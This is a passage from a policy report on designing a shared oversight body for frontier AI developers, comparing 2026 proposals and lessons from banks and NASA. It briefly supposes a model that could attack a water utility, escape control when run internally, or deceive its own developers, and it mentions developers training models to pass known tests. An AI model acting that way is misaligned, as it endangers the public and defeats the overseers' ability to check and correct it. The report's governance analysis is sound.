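- teamwork, which meant building business managers' knowledge into the tools while keeping control of the design;
- translation, or making sure that everyone could understand the results.

A shared safety body could apply this fairly directly, for example by designing a standard two-page risk summary for every developer's executives to fill in before each release. The executives would then see the body's questions at every launch, even when nobody thought to ask for its advice. Developers might also use the form more willingly if they helped design it.

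But two banks are a very small sample, and the researchers identified the four skills after they knew which department had more influence. A risk manager whose quarterly report is popular can also miss the loss that later bankrupts the bank, and neither publication shows that Saxon's risk managers prevented more losses than Anglo's.

Specialists can also gain influence by making themselves hard to replace. *A Selfless Integrator or a Selfish Quasi-Professional?*, from the Journal of Management Studies, summarises research on quality managers and similar staff in 12 Italian hospitals. Some gained lasting influence by sharing their knowledge openly and connecting groups that didn't normally work together, such as executives and doctors. Others kept their knowledge opaque and marketed themselves as consultants. According to a companion summary, *Advice to organizational professionals either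 be astutely selfless or serviceably selfish*, this second group built a niche with autonomy and authority by combining managerial and clinical knowledge in a way that executives and senior doctors wanted but couldn't reproduce.

A shared safety body funded by fees would be tempted to keep its methods to itself, because developers have to keep coming back if only its staff understand its tests. But outsiders then can't check whether the tests are any good, and the developers' own engineers don't learn to find the same faults earlier. A body that exists to spread safety knowledge has to share its methods, even if withholding them would make its own position more secure.

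Good analysis can fail when senior people have no part in it. Around 1970, a small group of planners at Shell's London headquarters wrote energy scenarios, one of which anticipated the tripling of oil prices that followed the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. The company ignored them because the planners had involved too few top leaders, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Senior leaders took more ownership of the later scenarios, which were perhaps less brilliant but influenced the company far more. Shell also had to train people and redesign its planning system before the method became established. The story comes from people who favour the method, and successful forecasts are easier to remember than failed ones. But it fits the evidence from the British banks, where risk managers gained influence by working with the people who would use their reports.

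### Rank and reporting lines in banks

It is harder to establish whether influential specialists reduce risk. The best data come from banks, because they publish details of their management every year and the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 tested them all at once. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

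They combined six facts about each bank into an index of how strong its risk management was. Four concern the chief risk officer, the person in charge of risk across the whole bank: whether the bank had one, whether the officer held executive rank, whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two are whether the board committee that oversaw risk included an independent director with financial experience, and whether it met more often than the average for such committees.

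The study measured each bank's risk by averaging the losses on its shares over the worst 5% of trading days each year, about 13 days. The mean across all banks and years was 4.7% a day. Banks with stronger risk management in one year had smaller losses on their worst days in the next. Each standard deviation on the index (roughly the gap between an average bank and one stronger than five in six) went with losses that were 5.4% smaller when the study compared banks with one another, and 13.2% smaller when it followed the same bank over time. The average loss on a bad day would therefore fall from 4.7% to about 4.4% in the first case and 4.1% in the second, a modest improvement.

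Banks that scored one standard deviation higher on the index before the crisis had bad-day losses about 11% smaller during it. Their profits and share returns were also much better, but Ellul and Yerramilli warn against relying on the size of those gaps, because the crisis comparison can't rule out other differences between the banks. They also cite a 2009 study by Keys and colleagues that found that mortgages from lenders with relatively well-paid risk managers defaulted less often.

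These results may arise because cautious banks both take fewer risks and hire powerful risk officers, rather than because the officers reduce risk. Evidence from Russia's 1998 financial crisis gives this explanation some support. Banks that did badly during the crisis had weaker risk management than other banks in the following years, and they didn't strengthen it any faster. They apparently didn't change how they did business.

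Ellul and Yerramilli tried to test whether stronger risk controls reduce a bank's losses or only reflect its caution. They followed the same banks over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences in attitude to risk between banks, and stronger controls were still linked with smaller losses. They also predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their controls between 1998 and 2000, since one bank's appetite for risk can't explain what its peers did. The link held again. But banks of similar size often do similar business, and in the longer series the peers' behaviour predicted each bank's index only moderately well. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude that both explanations are probably partly true, and that changes in banks' appetite for risk can't account for the whole result.

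No single ingredient explains the effect. When Ellul and Yerramilli replaced the index with the risk officer's relative pay and the quality of board oversight, neither had a clear link to bad-day losses once they followed the same bank over time. Having a risk officer can't explain much either, because all of the banks had one by 2008, up from 40% in 1994, and some still fared far worse than others. Outsiders therefore learn very little from a developer's appointment of a head of safety until they know the person's rank and pay, and whether the board committee meets.

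The stock market also does little to protect safety units. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with stronger risk management had higher share returns in the crisis years, but not in ordinary years. An executive who weakens the risk department during a boom may see no effect on the share price until it is too late to rebuild it.

The reporting line has attracted more attention than any other detail. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, studied 372 American banks between July 2007 and December 2008, when the banks' shares lost 38% on average. Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had significantly better share returns and profits than other banks, and banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did significantly worse. A plausible explanation is that a chief executive who wants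 growth can quietly set aside a warning that would slow it, but can't easily do so when the board has already heard it.

This result rests on a small number of banks. Information on reporting lines was available for only 85 of them. The risk officer reported to the board at seven and to the chief executive at six. The other 72 either had no risk officer or had one who reported to someone else. Two or three unusual banks in either of the small groups could have produced much of the difference, so other organisations can learn little from its size. Aebi and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no valid way to rule out another cause, such as a generally careful board that happened to prefer a direct reporting line.

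Their other results give less reason to rely on the board for protection. Banks with a higher share of independent directors didn't do better in the crisis, and in some tests they did worse. Aebi and colleagues suggest that boards had pushed banks to take risks that seemed good for shareholders at the time. Neither putting the risk officer on the bank's top management team nor having a separate risk committee made a clear difference to share returns. Reporting directly to the board is probably worthwhile, but it helps only if the directors want to hear bad news, and directors who represent investors in a company racing its competitors may not.

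### How centres of excellence form and spread knowledge

Large firms sometimes designate a "centre of excellence", a unit they consider their best source of some expertise, and ask it to spread that expertise to their other units. A carmaker might find that its Canadian factory paints cars better than its other factories and ask it to teach them. The plan for a shared safety body is similar, except that the body would teach competing companies.

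*Centers of Excellence in Multinational Corporations* (2002), by Tony Frost, Julian Birkinshaw and Prescott Ensign, used a survey of 99 foreign-owned subsidiaries in Canada to study how these centres form. It defines a centre of excellence as a unit whose abilities the firm explicitly recognises as valuable and intends other units to use. The results suggested that these abilities came from investment by the parent company and from the unit's dealings with capable organisations inside and outside the firm.

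On this account, a unit develops a skill before it is named a centre of excellence. The Canadian factory first learns to paint cars well, with its parent's money and help from good suppliers, and only then does head office hold it up as a model. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have a name and a mandate before it had any record of expertise. It could establish one sooner by taking over a team that developers already respect. The survey covers only one country at one time, and it shows how centres come about but not whether the rest of the firm improves.

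A firm can also lose expertise when the people who hold it leave. In 1998 Karl Moore and Birkinshaw described three forms of centre in global service firms: those formed around a single well-known expert, small teams in one place, and networks of specialists in many cities who shared a database. A firm can set up a centre around one expert quickly, but it may have nothing left when that expert resigns. A shared safety body that opens with one famous scientist and no experienced deputies would run the same risk.

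Recognising and funding a centre of excellence doesn't guarantee that the rest of the firm learns from it. Gabriel Szulanski's *Exploring Internal Stickiness* (1996) examined 122 attempts by eight companies to transfer a good practice from one unit to another. The main obstacles were the receiving unit's lack of the background knowledge needed to use the practice, uncertainty about exactly why the practice worked, and a difficult relationship between the two units. These mattered more than jealousy or reluctance to use an idea from elsewhere, which managers often blame for failed transfers.

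All three obstacles are likely in AI safety. A small developer may not have engineers who can run a complicated test for dangerous behaviour. The people who designed the test may not know which part of it catches the danger. And a developer whose release has just been criticised may not want to learn from its critics. Publishing a good test is probably easier than getting developers to use it well, so a shared body would do better to also send someone to run the test alongside the developer's engineers the first few times.

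### How long central expert offices last

The project management office is a more ordinary kind of central unit, and researchers have studied far more of them. These offices set common methods for a firm's projects, train project managers and report on progress. Some also run projects themselves. In 2007, Brian Hobbs and Monique Aubry of the University of Quebec in Montreal published a survey of 500 such offices. About half were no more than two years old. More than two in five respondents said someone had recently questioned whether their office was relevant or should exist.

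The ages measure how long existing offices had been open, not how long offices last. If the number of offices doubles every two years, half of them will be under two years old even if none ever closes. Project management offices were fashionable at the time, so part of the pattern probably reflects new openings. Aubry, Hobbs and two colleagues later examined 17 cases in which firms had transformed their offices, and found no single cause. Changes elsewhere in the firm, such as a reorganisation or a new executive, often contributed, and the office hadn't necessarily failed.

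The challenges to the offices' existence are easier to interpret. Project managers can see what a central office costs and how long its forms take, but its benefit is largely mistakes, delays and overspending that didn't happen. The problem is worse for safety work, because serious accidents are rarer than late projects. A developer could pay for a shared safety body for five years without an accident and reasonably wonder whether the body had made any difference.

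One remedy is to keep a record of problems found and fixed, with an estimate of what each would have cost. Another is to commit several years of funding at the start, so that a new finance director who questions the need for the body can't close it alone. The survey doesn't test either remedy, but it suggests that a new office should expect an early challenge to its existence.

### NASA before and after the Columbia accident

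The clearest case of a safety unit that depended on the people it checked comes from NASA. On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck the left wing during launch 16 days earlier. Engineers had wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit, but shuttle programme managers cancelled the request.

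In its report that August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that safety staff had attended the important meetings during the flight but had been passive, and hadn't given worried engineers another way to reach senior managers. The board attributed this partly to the safety organisation's reliance on the shuttle programme for its resources, which gave the programme's managers a large say in how closely they were scrutinised. The safety organisation also couldn't carry out detailed analysis of its own. The board concluded that pressure over cost and schedule could easily influence safety discussions even if nobody intended it.

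NASA had already tried to fix this. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission called for a safety office independent of the programmes, and NASA set one up at headquarters. But that office had no direct authority over the safety staff at the space centres, who still depended on the programmes. The safety function looked independent on an organisation chart, but in practice it resembled what Dalton had described.

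The Columbia board did not think better advice would be enough. It recommended that NASA take the shuttle's technical requirements away from the programme and give them to an independent technical authority. Headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would have several powers that the programme had held until then:

- to set and maintain technical standards;
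- to grant every waiver, meaning permission to fly although some part doesn't meet a requirement;
- to decide which events count as anomalies that need investigation;
- to verify independently that the shuttle was ready to launch.

The power over waivers mattered because waivers had become routine. The shuttle had about 4,200 components whose failure could destroy it, and more than 3,000 of them flew under waivers. A programme manager who is behind schedule has an obvious reason to sign another waiver. The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own budget and line authority over the shuttle's safety staff.

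NASA began to set up the technical authority over the next two years. It first appointed engineers who were personally responsible for particular technical fields. In 2006 it moved the authority to the engineering leadership of its space centres, which is outside the programmes' chain of command. This separated the authority from the programmes less than the board's design did, because the same centres also do the programmes' work.

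The new arrangement was soon tested at a review in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recorded that the shuttle Discovery was not ready to fly, because foam could still break away from its fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch anyway. Both men accepted his decision, partly because the crew could shelter in the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

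The safe landing doesn't prove that Griffin was right, because a risky decision can turn out well by luck. During Columbia's last flight in 2003, the engineers' concerns got no further than the programme's managers. The important difference in 2006 was that two officials whose budgets didn't depend on the shuttle programme sent their objection to the head of the agency in writing, and he had to overrule them openly.

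NASA had meanwhile created a second body, which could only advise. It announced the NASA Engineering and Safety Center in July 2003, a month before the board reported, and opened it in November at the Langley Research Center in Virginia. The Center examines difficult technical problems for any NASA programme. Headquarters pays tens of millions of dollars a year for it, so a programme manager who asks for help doesn't have to find the money and can't threaten to withdraw it. Others can also ask for an assessment, including an engineer who disagrees with the programme.

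The Center has a small permanent core. Senior specialists, called technical fellows, each lead a field such as materials or software and can call on hundreds of engineers from NASA's centres, industry and universities. These engineers return to their usual jobs after an assessment. A review board of senior engineers approves the findings before the Center issues them. The Center's first director, Ralph Roe, had managed the office responsible for the shuttle's vehicle engineering during Columbia's last flight. He knew the vehicle very well, but his appointment also shows how hard it is to find experts who played no part in the decisions they will later judge.

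The Center carried out more than a thousand assessments in its first two decades. One of the best known was for the Department of Transportation, which asked in 2010 whether faulty electronics could explain reports of Toyota cars accelerating on their own. After ten months the team had found no such fault, but it warned that this didn't prove there was none. In 2013 an expert witness who had examined the software for longer told an Oklahoma jury that he had found defects that could cause such acceleration, and the jury found against Toyota. Even a very good team can miss a fault when it has limited time with someone else's product. A shared AI safety body that found no fault would also need to warn that one might still exist.

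The large number of assessments is evidence that people use the Center, but it doesn't measure how many accidents the Center prevented. The shuttle's later safety record doesn't measure this either. NASA lost two shuttles in 113 flights before it made these changes, and none in the 22 flights that followed. If the risk had stayed the same, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been about two in three. NASA also redesigned the fuel tank and began to inspect the shuttle in orbit, so even a longer run of safe flights wouldn't show how much the new bodies contributed.

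### Conditions that recur

Several conditions appear in more than one of these settings, but the evidence behind them varies a good deal.

| Condition | Where it appears | How strong the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| The managers under review don't control the specialists' budget or promotion | Dalton's plants; NASA before 2003 | Fairly strong. Detailed cases agree on how dependence silences specialists, but nobody has changed the funding alone and compared results |
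| The specialists have high rank and active support from the board | Ellul and Yerramilli; Aebi and colleagues | Moderate for rank and oversight together, weak for any particular reporting line |
| The specialists' tools become part of managers' routine | Mikes and colleagues; Daudigeos | Weak to moderate. The studies cover few organisations and measure influence, not accidents |
| The people who receive the knowledge are able to use it | Szulanski | Moderate. The sample covers many transfers, but relies on questionnaires |
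| The unit has secure support while it proves its value | Hobbs and Aubry; Shell | Weak. The survey shows that challenges are common, not that secure support overcomes them |

The first and third conditions can conflict. Specialists need separate funding and careers to stay independent, but they need close contact with managers to make tools that people will use. A tester who spends every week with a developer's engineers will understand the model better but may find it harder to report findings that embarrass them. *Bringing institutional change inside the organization* (Daudigeos and Pitesa, 2011) proposes that specialists can change an organisation more easily if they move around somewhat within its structure. The proposal is theoretical, but moving testers between developers every year or two would be one cheap way to try it.

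NASA dealt with the conflict by dividing the work. The technical authority decides whether a programme has met the requirements, while the Engineering and Safety Center helps programmes solve their problems and can't stop a launch. Engineers can therefore ask the Center for help without giving it a veto, and the technical authority doesn't have to be popular. If a shared safety body tries to be both a trusted adviser and an enforcer, developers may stop telling it things, as Dalton's foremen did.

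All of these organisations also had a person or board with authority over both the specialists and the managers they advised. Griffin could hear his safety chief and the shuttle programme and then decide between them. A bank's board can likewise decide between its risk officer and its chief executive. No study here isolates the effect of this authority, but most of the successful arrangements relied on it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have no common chief executive or board, so if one of them rejects a warning from their shared body, nobody has authority over both the company and the body to settle the dispute.

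## Choosing the body's powers and its board

The founders of a shared safety body must decide how much authority to ask developers or Congress for, and who will sit on the board that uses it. The 2026 proposals range from voluntary reviews to a federal power to block releases, but most contain very little about the board.

### Six powers in rising order

A shared safety body could bring developers together to discuss a danger, advise one of them privately, publish what it finds, certify models that meet a standard, delay a release for a fixed period, or block it until the developer meets a condition. The body needs more access, more skill and a firmer legal basis to use the stronger powers.

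| Power | Access | Expertise | Legal basis | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convene | Whatever the developers choose to bring | Enough to know whom to invite | An agreement on what they may share | None needed |
| Advise privately | The model, before its release | Skilled testers | A contract that protects secrets | A chance to correct errors |
| Publish | The model, and evidence that will stand up in public | Testers, and people who can judge what is safe to reveal | A right to publish without the developer's consent | A right to reply before publication |
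| Certify | The same for every applicant, with records of how each one works | A test that gives the same result when someone repeats it | A written standard, and buyers or a law that require the certificate | A review by people who didn't run the test |
| Delay | Early notice of release dates | The ability to judge a finding within days | A contract with penalties, or a statute | A hearing within days |
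| Block | Continuing access, including to models that the developer uses only internally | The ability to judge whether a repair works | A statute | An independent court |

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on the 20th of the month. On the 10th, a tester finds that the model can break into a water utility's control system without human help.

If a developer finds a dangerous ability in its model ten days before launch, a body that can only convene meetings could bring the member developers' safety chiefs together that week. One of them may have seen the same ability in another model and know how to suppress it. But the developer may not want its competitors to hear about the weakness so close to launch, and the meeting may end without any agreement.

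A body with the power to advise could recommend a three-week delay while engineers repair the model. But a developer racing a competitor may believe the warning and still release the model on the 20th, and the public won't know that anyone objected.

If the body could publish its findings, it could announce that a model has a dangerous ability the developer hasn't fixed, and customers, insurers and officials could then put pressure on the company. However, criminals could learn from a detailed announcement what the model is good for, while the public would have little reason to believe a vague one. A developer that gives access voluntarily may also withdraw it after one embarrassing announcement. The Council on Foreign Relations proposal has three levels of disclosure: ratings for everyone, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous abilities. It would set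 these levels from the start, because governments tend to classify more and more when nobody has defined the limits.

A certifying body could refuse to certify the model, but the refusal matters only if someone requires a certificate, such as a cloud company that won't host uncertified models or a government department that won't buy them. Otherwise the developer can release the model on time without one.

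A safety body can also grant certificates too easily. The Council on Foreign Relations paper compares a body that depends on developers for funding to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose bonds they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. AI systems also change between tests, so a certificate may describe a model that the developer has since altered. The paper therefore proposes certifying the developer's testing and monitoring processes instead of a single version of the model.

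The power to delay could move the release back by 30 days. Engineers would have time to confirm the finding and attempt a repair, but false alarms would hold up safe models. Suppose developers release 20 models a year, of which two are dangerous, and the test catches 90% of dangerous models but wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. On average, the body would delay 1.8 dangerous models and 1.8 safe ones each year, so half of its delays would be unnecessary. A quick second test would spare many of the safe models the full month's wait. A developer that disagrees with the body could also wait for the delay to end and then release the model.

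Only the power to block can stop a developer that understands the danger and intends to go ahead. The body could keep the model off the market until the developer shows that the model can no longer attack the utility. Mistakes with this power do the most harm, because a wrong decision can last indefinitely. Officials might also misuse the power for political reasons, or be so afraid of the consequences that they never use it. Keeping a model from the public also doesn't stop the developer from running it internally, where it could still escape control.

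Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, tries to limit these dangers in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). Under its proposal, named senior officials could halt the development, internal use or release of a model in an emergency. The order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to grant the extension.

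### Where the 2026 proposals fall on this scale

Hassabis's standards body would start low on the scale of powers and could later reach the top. Under the plan he set out in July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, developers would at first voluntarily share their models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would use benchmark scores to decide which models count as frontier models, and would update its tests perhaps every quarter. It would eventually write its own tests and keep them secret so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them.

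In the example, the finding would arrive on day 20 of a full 30-day review, and during the voluntary phase the developer could still release the model on day 30. Once the reviews had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States, which would give the body the power to block deployment there. Hassabis doesn't say who would judge that the reviews were good enough, or by when. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI* that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio accepts the practical case for a voluntary start but wants a "clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory reviews.

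Hassabis adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading laboratories if necessary. That role would go well beyond reviewing finished models, because the body would have to know what each developer is training and how fast. He mentions the idea only in passing and doesn't explain how it would work.

Hassabis works for Google, but the company's own plan is milder than his. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization, or FARO, which industry would fund and a government agency would oversee. Each developer would publish a safety framework and, before a major release, attest to the FARO that it had followed the framework. Professional audit firms would check compliance once a year using a predefined set of documents. The developer could correct problems before the auditors finished their report,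 which would go to the FARO in confidence.

These steps might well miss the danger to the water utility. If the developer's framework has no threshold for such an ability, its attestation can be truthful, and the annual audit may be months away. The early FARO would therefore mostly check procedures, a role somewhere between private advice and certification. Google would add tests of the models against common standards once those standards exist. The company's summary of the plan, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026), describes the audits as voluntary, although the older regulators that Google cites as examples write binding rules.

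In June, Amodei argued that the government should have the legal power to block dangerous deployments, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports. The federal agency he proposes would have this power, the strongest on the scale, from its first day and could stop the release on the 20th. Anthropic's accompanying framework (2026) would require developers to test for a defined set of catastrophic risks and publish the results.

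The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes further duties, including a risk report at least every six months and a report of any serious security incident within 15 days. Each developer would hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to it, and a rating and assignment system would keep developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator. A shared safety body could at most be one of these evaluators, since the agency would make the decisions. Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its dominance.

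According to Axios, Altman wants an American-led international forum that certifies countries and companies and uses access to frontier models and markets to make them comply. A country that fails certification could lose access to the best models, but this threat works best against those that depend on American models. A developer such as OpenAI has its own models, so the forum could put pressure on it only by restricting its access to markets.

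OpenAI has separately proposed a blueprint for federal law. One element, which Khan (2026) describes in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* as "reverse federalism", would write recent and pending state laws into a national law.

### Pachocki's limit on capability

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit that would apply long before a release. Developers would agree not to build models beyond a certain level of capability until they could monitor AI behaviour better. His suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its logarithm is the model's average error on a test text:

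log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

N is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would score 0, so lower scores are better.

*OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports perplexity scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76, and the company expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 was on average as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. That number falls to 2.1 at a score of 0.76 and to 2.0 at 0.69. Small differences in the score may matter a great deal, so a shared limit would need very accurate measurement. OpenAI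 acknowledges that it had little test data, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026).

The measure also leaves out what developers do after the first stage of training. The published figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. Yet GPT-5.2 could do far more, largely because OpenAI had trained it to reason. A limit set just above GPT-4's figure would have allowed GPT-5.2. It might also miss the attack on the water utility if the model had learned that skill in later training.

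Pachocki lists several of these weaknesses himself and would combine perplexity with other measurements. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, calls perplexity a natural measure to track and set limits on. Anthropic has said it prefers tests of specific abilities, but thezvi complains that the company hasn't named a concrete alternative.

Developers' models are hard to compare because OpenAI measured its own on unpublished internal code and developers divide text into tokens in different ways. A shared body could keep one secret collection of texts, run every developer's model on it and score the models per character instead of per token. But measurement alone wouldn't create a limit. Pachocki has proposed a power to delay but has not yet proposed who would exercise it. He also didn't specify the first limit or when it should apply (Mint's *Sam Altman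 joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki in calling for common*), or who would verify that developers had met the condition for passing it (IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*, 2026).

### How FINRA works, and what critics say about it

The model for both Hassabis and Google is FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation (SRO) for American brokers. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) explains the legal arrangement.

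A brokerage firm that deals with the public generally has to join FINRA and help fund it through fees. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA and can approve, rewrite or delete its rules. Approved rules have the force of law for members.

FINRA's examiners then check whether firms follow the rules. Suppose they find that a broker has bought and sold shares dozens of times in a retired client's account, mainly to earn commission. FINRA can fine him, suspend him or bar him from the business, whereas an unsupervised industry club could expel him but couldn't stop him from working as a broker. He can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

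FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Public governors cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm, while industry governors must have a current or recent association with one.

Critics say that FINRA is too lenient. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the firms that fund it over ordinary investors. Its former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, says its fines are so low that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to follow the rules. For example, if compliance costs a firm $20 million a year and it expects a $5 million fine every second year, breaking the rules saves it $17.5 million a year.

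Kahn also cites an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises on securities litigation. FINRA had gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" as a warning to investors, but it labelled none in the first year. Using public information, SLCG found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label, though its business gives it some interest in finding misconduct. The critics' evidence shows that a body can have strong powers and a public majority on its board and still be reluctant to act. It doesn't show that direct regulation would be stricter, because none of the critics compares FINRA with a government agency that regulates the same firms.

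A version of FINRA for AI would face two problems that FINRA doesn't. According to the Council on Foreign Relations paper, FINRA's examinations have never produced information that was itself a national security asset, but a test of a frontier model easily could. FINRA also has thousands of members, so it loses little income when it expels one, whereas an AI body with five equal contributors would lose a fifth of its income.

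### Thomas's board and the double majority

Thomas proposed a supervised SRO for AI in April 2026, before Google published its version, and he has described the board in more detail than the companies have. The board would approve rules and decide disputes, while the staff would draft the rules and examine developers.

Member developers would elect the industry governors together, so no company would have a seat of its own. Thomas thinks this would make it harder for one company to push through rules that mainly hurt its rivals. Each founding company might need its own seat at first to make the plan politically acceptable, but elected seats would replace these once membership had grown. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three.

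Such a majority is thin. On a board like FINRA's, the independent governors win by 12 votes to 10 if they all vote together. If one sides with the industry, the vote is tied at 11, and if two do, the industry wins 12 to 10. The Council on Foreign Relations paper warns of "composition drift", in which the public governors' interests gradually change until the board no longer puts the public first. A change in two governors' interests would be enough to cause this on a board like FINRA's.

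Thomas would guard against this with a double majority. A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose each new independent governor. The candidate would then need the support of more than half of the industry governors and more than half of the independent governors. With FINRA's numbers, that means at least 6 of the 10 industry governors and 7 of the 12 independent governors.

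| Independent votes (of 12) | Industry votes (of 10) | Total (of 22) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 16 (73%) | Fails |
| 6 | 10 | 16 (73%) | Fails |
| 7 | 6 | 13 (59%) | Succeeds |

A candidate supported by every independent governor and four industry governors has 73% of the votes and still fails, while another can succeed with 59% if enough governors on each side support them. The rule stops the industry from filling the independent seats with its friends, and stops the independent governors from choosing people whom the developers would never trust.

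But the rule lets five industry governors, fewer than a quarter of the board, reject any candidate. If three independent governors reach the end of their terms and the industry side rejects every replacement, the industry will have a majority of ten to nine. Thomas doesn't propose a way to break such a deadlock. The founders could let departing governors stay until someone replaces them, or let the supervisor fill a seat that has been empty for six months.

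The rule may also favour cautious candidates. Thomas wants independent governors who resemble activist investors, with the judgement and political skill to challenge a company. Industry governors have good reason to vote against such people and for someone less confrontational, such as a respected professor who dislikes conflict.

Under Thomas's plan, the government would have only a limited say over the board. The supervisor could veto a candidate who had won both votes but couldn't appoint one. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. Thomas considers this protection from removal especially important because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so the SRO's board would be better protected from political pressure than its supervisor. Because there would be no existing board to select the first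 independent governors, Congress would have to name them in the statute or set up a selection committee with members from industry, the supervisor, civil society and politics.

### Making and enforcing the rules

An industry body might write one set of weak rules and stop there. To prevent this, Thomas's plan would let the supervisor request a rule on a particular subject by a legal deadline, and write its own if the SRO didn't respond adequately. Developers would presumably rather draft a strict rule themselves than leave it to officials who know less about their models.

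The supervisor would also have to approve every rule. American courts don't let a private body make binding law without government approval, and some have indicated that the supervisor must also be able to edit the rules. A politically motivated supervisor could abuse that power, so Thomas would limit which subjects its edits could cover, require it to give reasons and let courts review disputes.

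Thomas's enforcement plan would separate the people who design the tests from those who examine the developers. Examiners would review every stage of a model's development and use, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. A model would have to pass safety tests before anyone could deploy it, even inside the company. If a developer contested a finding, the two sides would first try to agree on a remedy. If they couldn't, the dispute would go to a formal decision, which the developer could appeal to the SRO's board, then the supervisor, then a federal court.

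In the example, the model failed on the 10th and the developer disagrees. A full set of appeals could easily take a year, by which time competitors would have better models and winning would do the developer little good. But if the developer could release the model during the appeal, a later decision against it would come too late to protect the water utility. The rules therefore need to specify whether the developer must hold the model back during an appeal. Thomas doesn't discuss this, but ARI argues that when the two sides dispute whether a safeguard is adequate, development or deployment should stop until they resolve it. Under that default, appeals must be fast to be fair to developers.

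Thomas gives three reasons to expect that an industry body would really enforce its rules:

- Developers want someone to scrutinise their rivals, and some company will always gain from the enforcement of a particular rule.
- The law would oblige the SRO to enforce its rules and let the supervisor punish it for neglect.
- The supervisor could act directly against a developer, so the SRO would lose influence if it did nothing.

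The first reason is the weakest, because a company that demands a strict examination of a competitor can expect one in return, and a handful of companies that meet regularly may prefer to leave one another alone. The other two reasons depend on an active supervisor. Thomas expects the SRO to handle examinations and lighter penalties, such as extra tests, while the supervisor concentrates on large fines and suspending released models.

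He would also weaken the developers' control over the budget by funding the body through a charge on companies that sell computing power, who would pass it on to all their customers. Congress would set a minimum and a maximum, so developers couldn't underfund the body and it couldn't grow without limit. No single developer could then threaten the body by withholding a contribution, although the largest buyers of computing power would still pay much of the charge indirectly.

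### The case against letting industry write the rules

ARI accepts that developers know the most about their models and should contribute to the standards, but insists that "input is different from authorship". Even the most knowledgeable people shouldn't write the rules if they would profit from weak ones. Their knowledge also makes weak rules harder for others to spot. For example, a test that looks demanding may leave out the one thing the company's model does badly.

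The developers' record supports this concern. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* reports that, over two years, each of the three leading developers walked back or worked around its own safety commitments, and that no outside standard stopped them. ARI is campaigning for government regulation, so it has an interest in this interpretation. Still, companies can rewrite voluntary commitments whenever they like, and they have the strongest reason to do so when a commitment would prevent a release.

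Industry can also narrow what counts as a danger. Google would define frontier models by their ability to assist cyberattacks or help create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. ARI would cover those dangers as well as large-scale manipulation, automated AI research and loss of human control. A model that deceives its own developers could therefore fall outside Google's definition, even if no rule is obviously weak. Gondwe (2026) objects in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* that Google is setting those boundaries itself.

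Capture can produce strict rules as well as weak ones, because large companies can benefit from rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Thomas acknowledges that established developers would try to set the membership threshold to their own advantage, and he would have the supervisor set it instead.

A Council on Foreign Relations paper questions whether the right mix of governors can solve these problems and proposes dividing the work instead. Only money from outside the industry would pay for the standards that define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Developers would fund shared testing equipment, and institutions with a record of public service, such as the research organisation RAND, would evaluate the models. An AI company could then pay for the computers that run a test without influencing what counts as a pass. Neutral money is hard to find, however, because government budgets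 change with each Congress and some philanthropists who care about AI safety own shares in AI companies.

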